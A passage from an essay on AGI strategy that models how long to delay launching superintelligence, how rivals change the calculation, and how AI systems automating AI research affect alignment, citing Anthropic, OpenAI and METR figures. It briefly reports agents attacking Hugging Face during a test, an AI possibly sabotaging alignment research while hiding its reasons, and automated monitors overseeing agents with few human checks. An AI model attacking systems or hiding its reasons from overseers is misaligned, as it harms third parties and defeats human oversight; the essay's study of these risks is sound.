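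An anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a longer delay even before it happens, as long as people could foresee it. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, since most people alive today could expect to live until then.

A commenter complained that he had examined what such a breakthrough would change without estimating how likely it was. The objection is strong because his main tables assume that the risk of death stays constant until launch. Another reader proposed cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it has even a modest chance of working, people who die during a delay may not have lost everything.

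Bostrom agreed that progress in either preserving people for later revival or treating ageing would justify a longer wait. He thought there was at least a somewhat decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough to revive them, but hardly anyone signs up. Research on ageing has been slow, and any treatment would take time to reach most of the world. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which is another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

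He still gave no probability. A donor who holds a person-affecting view has a reason to fund research on ageing as well as AI safety, since each makes it easier to wait for the other.

### Breadth, rivals and the length of the wait

Bostrom mentions an earlier model, made for the impersonal view, in which the best moment to launch is when the benefit of further safety work just equals the danger of waiting. The following version uses invented numbers to illustrate how varied research and rival projects affect the answer. The risk from launching starts at *p* and falls at a rate *r* a year, and other catastrophes strike at a rate *h* a year. If people wait *T* years, the chance of a good outcome is

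e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rT*))

The first part is the chance that nothing else destroys humanity before the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. The best delay is

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*r* + *h*)/*h*)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the risk from launching now is 50 percent. On the impersonal view, *h* covers only catastrophes that end humanity's prospects, so it might be 0.2 percent a year. On the person-affecting view, any death ends that person's chance to benefit, so *h* is about 2.5 percent a year, and the "good outcome" is that a given person lives to see a safe launch.

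| Whose survival counts | *h* | *r* | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | 0.002 | 0.05 | 51 years | 87% |
| Humanity's | 0.002 | 0.10 | 32 years | 92% |
| A person alive now | 0.025 | 0.05 | 8 years | 54% |
| A person alive now | 0.025 | 0.10 | 9 years | 64% |

Launching now gives a 50 percent chance in every row. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still want launch dates 43 years apart if only one of them counts ordinary deaths in *h*. Children selected as embryos would have time to become researchers during a wait of 51 years, but not during one of 8 or 9 years.

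Broad cultivation and varied research matter because they can raise *r*. Doubling *r* from 0.05 to 0.10 raises humanity's chance from 87 to 92 percent, even though the wait is 19 years shorter. They matter more when people won't wait that long. With a delay of only ten years, doubling *r* raises the chance from 68 to 80 percent. With no delay, doubling *r* makes no difference, because nobody has time to use what the researchers would have learned.

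Rival projects make waiting more dangerous. Suppose rivals launch at a rate of 0.2 a year, so that the first launch comes after five years on average, and suppose every such launch is fatal. The total danger of waiting is then 0.202 a year, and with *r* at 0.05 the best delay is zero. Waiting a single year would lower humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 43 percent. Under these assumptions, a careful project should launch immediately, even if it thinks its system has an even chance of killing everyone. Waiting would make sense only if *r* were above 0.202, about four times the value assumed here.

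But this result depends on rivals always failing. If a rival's launch is no riskier than one's own would be on the same day, there is no reason to launch first. The best delay is then 51 years again, although a rival will almost certainly launch before that. Humanity's chance of a good outcome is about 59 percent, which is higher than if one launched now but much lower than the 87 percent it would be without rivals.

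Most people in a race think their rivals are more dangerous than themselves, but not certain to fail. Suppose a rival's chance of success is always a fixed fraction of one's own. If *r* is 0.05, a project with a 50 percent chance of launching safely today should launch at once only if its rival's chance is below 38 percent. If *r* is 0.10, the threshold falls to about 26 percent. Faster safety research therefore makes it reasonable to be more patient with a careless rival. Leaders are tempted to exaggerate their rival's carelessness, and a project that does so may launch years too early.

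If rivals are equally risky, getting rid of them raises humanity's chance from 59 to 87 percent in this example, while doubling *r* raises it only to 66 percent. That favours a single project over broader research, but only if the project waits the full 51 years. If it launches as soon as it can, humanity's chance is 50 percent, which is worse than leaving the rivals in place and waiting.

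## What changes when AI systems do the research

Goertzel budgeted for 33 staff, and Benson-Tilsen worried about how long children take to grow up. Both assumed that people would do the research leading to AGI, but by late 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of it. If these systems can also do alignment research, a funder could buy computing power instead of waiting for cleverer people. However, they also speed up capabilities research, and someone still has to check whether their answers are right.

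### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

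Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26 percent in August. It did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured, so even when Claude leads, a person still sets the task and watches over it. Anthropic worked out the levels from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-produced work is risky.

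OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In a later update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that by October its agents (AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves) could finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

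A company can hand more work to AI without making faster progress, so speed has to be measured separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

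Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR also warns that its estimate may overstate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

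Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these polls very little weight, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

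The best public scores on Epoch AI's index have risen steadily, which seems to contradict METR. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration only becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. By thezvi's naive extrapolation, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, may be less than a year away. METR is more cautious. It saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. If progress keeps accelerating, a short lead is more likely to become decisive.

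### Buying safety research with computing power

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, 2025) suggests that automation could turn alignment from a problem people can't solve in time into a matter of "devoting enough compute to it". This would greatly strengthen the case for one fast project. Alignment has few researchers, and training more takes years, so until now a careful project couldn't quickly improve safety by spending more money. With automated researchers, it could move thousands of them to alignment in an afternoon.

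Anthropic's figures suggest that safety research has room to grow. During one week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety. Raising that to 24 percent would give safety research four times as much while taking only about 19 percent from everything else. As Business Today notes, Anthropic calls the 6 percent estimate conservative, and computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

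If AI systems speed up alignment research, a project following Aschenbrenner's plan could manage with a much shorter lead. The leading project would also have the best automated researchers. Companies already use models internally that outsiders can't rent, so an independent group trying to automate alignment research would have to use weaker ones.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the most encouraging experiment so far, which the company published in April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a small version of a central question in alignment, because people may one day have to supervise systems cleverer than themselves.

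The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Their methods were judged by how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when it learned from correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60 points and the strong model 80, a method that reached 70 would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing power.

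The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, though, while two people working a normal week would have put in about 80. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment is good evidence that AI systems can quickly search for a better alignment method when somebody has already worked out how to measure one, which nobody has done for superintelligence.

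OpenAI evidently still wants people for this work. It reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, as it hired new researchers and existing staff moved into the field. The time grew faster after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

### Who judges the results

If AI makes experiments almost free, research can go only as fast as people can decide which experiments to run and which results to believe. Anthropic similarly expects human review to become the bottleneck for its own software if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

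Using AI systems to do research could speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, because capabilities researchers can often see from a test score whether an idea worked. Suppose human judgement takes up 10 percent of the time in capabilities research and 50 percent in alignment research, and AI systems do everything else ten times faster. Capabilities research then takes 0.1 + 0.9/10, or 19 percent, of the time it used to, so it goes about 5.3 times as fast. Alignment research takes 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 55 percent, of the time it used to, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. As long as people did all the judging at the old pace, even infinitely fast AI systems could at most double the speed of alignment research.

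These shares are invented, but they show how part of the case for broad cultivation could survive automation. If good judges can divide the work between them, doubling their number in this example makes alignment research 33 percent faster before automation and 83 percent faster after it. Making the AI systems another ten times faster, without adding judges, would speed up the research by only about 9 percent. So as long as AI systems can't judge alignment research themselves, automation makes people who can judge it more valuable.

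People also find it hard to judge research before someone has tried it. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford asked more than 100 language researchers to write research proposals or to review them without knowing which came from an AI system. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. The following year, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote it up for review. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the experts' ideas, which erased the AI's earlier advantage. Newer models may have better ideas than the one tested, which is now two years out of date, but a funder relying on the first reviews would still have overestimated the AI's ideas.

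AI systems may also learn to judge what research to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. The best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the human 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64 percent. Anthropic says the comparison favours the models, because it deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly. The improvement over five months is more informative than either figure. But another copy of Claude decided which suggestion was better, so the results depend on Claude's judgement.

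Anthropic already relies on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, mostly by other automated systems, and people look at about 50 of them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that because of the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan is in a position to act on this. But people see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so most of the oversight depends on whether AI systems detect what matters.

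Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

A company can run a million copies of its best model, but the copies will tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Si and colleagues (2024) had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were not duplicates, so twenty times as much computing power would have been a poor substitute for one person who thought differently.

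Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

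Some of this agreement between models is harmless. A good exam question has one especially tempting wrong answer, which might fool two human experts too, and sometimes the answer key is wrong and the models are right. But AI companies also train their models on much of the same internet text, and often on text that other models wrote.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own, and that models' errors were becoming more alike as the models improved. If that continues, adding a second company's model as a reviewer will protect people less over time, just as extra review groups add little when they all reason alike. But they also found that a strong model gained more from a weak supervisor when the two knew different things. A somewhat less capable checker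 may be worth having if it is different enough.

AI may also narrow what human scientists study. In January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published an analysis in *Nature* of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research done with AI covered a range of topics about 4.6 percent narrower than research done without it, and led to 22 percent less engagement between scientists working on related questions. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

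A reduction of 4.6 percent is small, and productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI. Most of the papers predate today's chatbots, so "AI" here often means a program that classifies images or predicts the shape of a protein. Research agents might make the narrowing worse by all proposing the same projects, or they might reverse it by making neglected subjects easier to explore. Still, using AI benefited each scientist even though the field as a whole became narrower, which is the same problem Kitcher's chemists had when each of them sensibly chose X-rays.

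### Building AI as a varied team

Perhaps AI systems themselves could supply the missing variety. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that developers should build communities of different AI systems instead of a single superintelligent model. Singer is the philosopher who defended Hong and Page's experiment against Thompson's criticism. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI systems, since it doesn't depend on the problem solvers being human.

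Singer and Garzino Demo also expect a varied team to keep pursuing unpopular ideas for longer. For decades most doctors believed that stomach acid caused ulcers, partly because an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on bacteria, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. A team can also let some members make wild guesses while others check those guesses carefully, and it is hard for one researcher to do both well. Variety leads to arguments and misunderstandings in human teams, but Singer and Garzino Demo think AI teams would mostly avoid these problems.

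They don't think present systems qualify. Many large models route each piece of text to different internal "experts", but developers train all of these together towards the same goal, so they have the same blind spots. Telling a model to criticise its own work doesn't solve the problem either. If its training data left out a dangerous reaction between two chemicals, the model will lack that information whether it is playing the chemist or the critic.

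Developers could make a team of AI agents more diverse in three ways. The cheapest is to add randomness to a model's answers, so that some copies explore unlikely ideas. Developers can also give copies different roles, such as economist and political theorist. The most expensive is to use systems with different training data or basic designs. Singer and Garzino Demo add that the team's organisation matters. A single cautious manager in control of every agent may stop a strange idea before anyone has tested it, so they prefer separate groups that publish their results and check each other's without seeing how the other groups reached them.

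Singer and Garzino Demo's argument for assigning roles is hard to reconcile with their objection to having a model criticize itself. They claim that roles can bring the benefits of variety with only one underlying model, but an economist and a political theorist played by the same model would both lack whatever its training data left out. Only different data or designs would fill such gaps, and training a second frontier model costs far more than writing a second prompt. Models from different companies make correlated errors, which suggests that even training separate models may not be enough if everyone trains similar designs on similar text. Singer and Garzino Demo ran no experiments, so they can't say how different the models would have to be.

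James Evans, who also worked on the studies of replication and team size, makes a related argument in a 2026 paper with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They argue that an intelligence explosion would come from many people and AI systems working together, rather than from one godlike mind improving itself. They cite evidence that models trained to reason already simulate a kind of debate between different points of view. Singer and Garzino Demo would presumably reply that this debate takes place inside one model with one set of blind spots.

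One project could own the whole team, so this kind of variety doesn't require rival companies. General Groves paid for several ways of making bomb fuel, and the director of an AGI project could train several different models to check each other. A supporter of one fast project could accept nearly everything in the paper. It is mainly a proposal for making AI more capable, and its writers say they are optimistic about the attempt to build superintelligence. If varied teams are as inventive as the writers hope, they would help capabilities research as well as alignment.

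If an AI system might be sabotaging alignment research, its overseers also need to know the real reasons for its answers. Ordinary science can often do without this knowledge. Critics complain that a model's explanation of its answer may not give the real reason. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that human scientists can't reliably report their own thinking either, and that an explanation only has to help colleagues evaluate the claim. That is reasonable for a mathematical proof, which is valid whatever its author's motive, but in alignment research a convincing debate between several systems could hide the systems' real reasons.

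### AI tools for human judgement

AI could also help many people think better, which would be much faster than raising a new generation of better thinkers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want developers to speed up work on tools for forecasting, fact-checking, moral reflection, and negotiating and keeping agreements. For example, an AI inspector could check whether a rival's data centre was obeying a treaty without revealing the rival's secrets. This might help with the slowdown that the AI companies want but can't verify.

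Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect to bring most such tools forward by decades, because companies will eventually build whatever sells. But tools with few paying customers could come months or years earlier if somebody collected the right training data or designed good tests for them. Even a few weeks could matter if a protective tool arrived before the danger it was meant for as a result. A funder can also speed up a tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires other people to agree. They suggest that around 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up these tools now.

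They offer no trial evidence, but other researchers have tested some of these uses. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast real events. Those with an advanced AI assistant were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that made no forecasts. An hour of training in probability gives a much smaller gain of 6 to 11 percent. But an assistant told to be overconfident helped about as much as one told to follow good forecasting practice, though the second assistant did better when the researchers left out one unusual question. Until someone explains why the overconfident assistant helped, the result is weak evidence that people had learned to judge better.

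In another trial, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people agree. Their system read a small group's opinions on a divisive political question and drafted a statement the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The participants had no money or power at stake, however, so negotiating a treaty between two governments would be a far harder test.

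In schools, the effect of AI help on learning depends on how the tool works. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, but did no better on the exam than students without a chatbot. The tools helped most while students were using them, which may be enough for a forecaster but not for someone who must later check an AI system's work independently.

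Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that better coordination tools could help a small clique seize power or help people make binding threats. Humanity might also lock in a mistake by using these tools to commit to certain choices too early. Their tools for forecasting and fact-checking seem less dangerous, but they could make human judges' conclusions more alike. If reviewers at five universities all ask the same assistant whether an alignment method is sound, they may all miss the same flaw. A funder could cheaply reduce that risk by paying some reviewers to reach a verdict before consulting the assistant.
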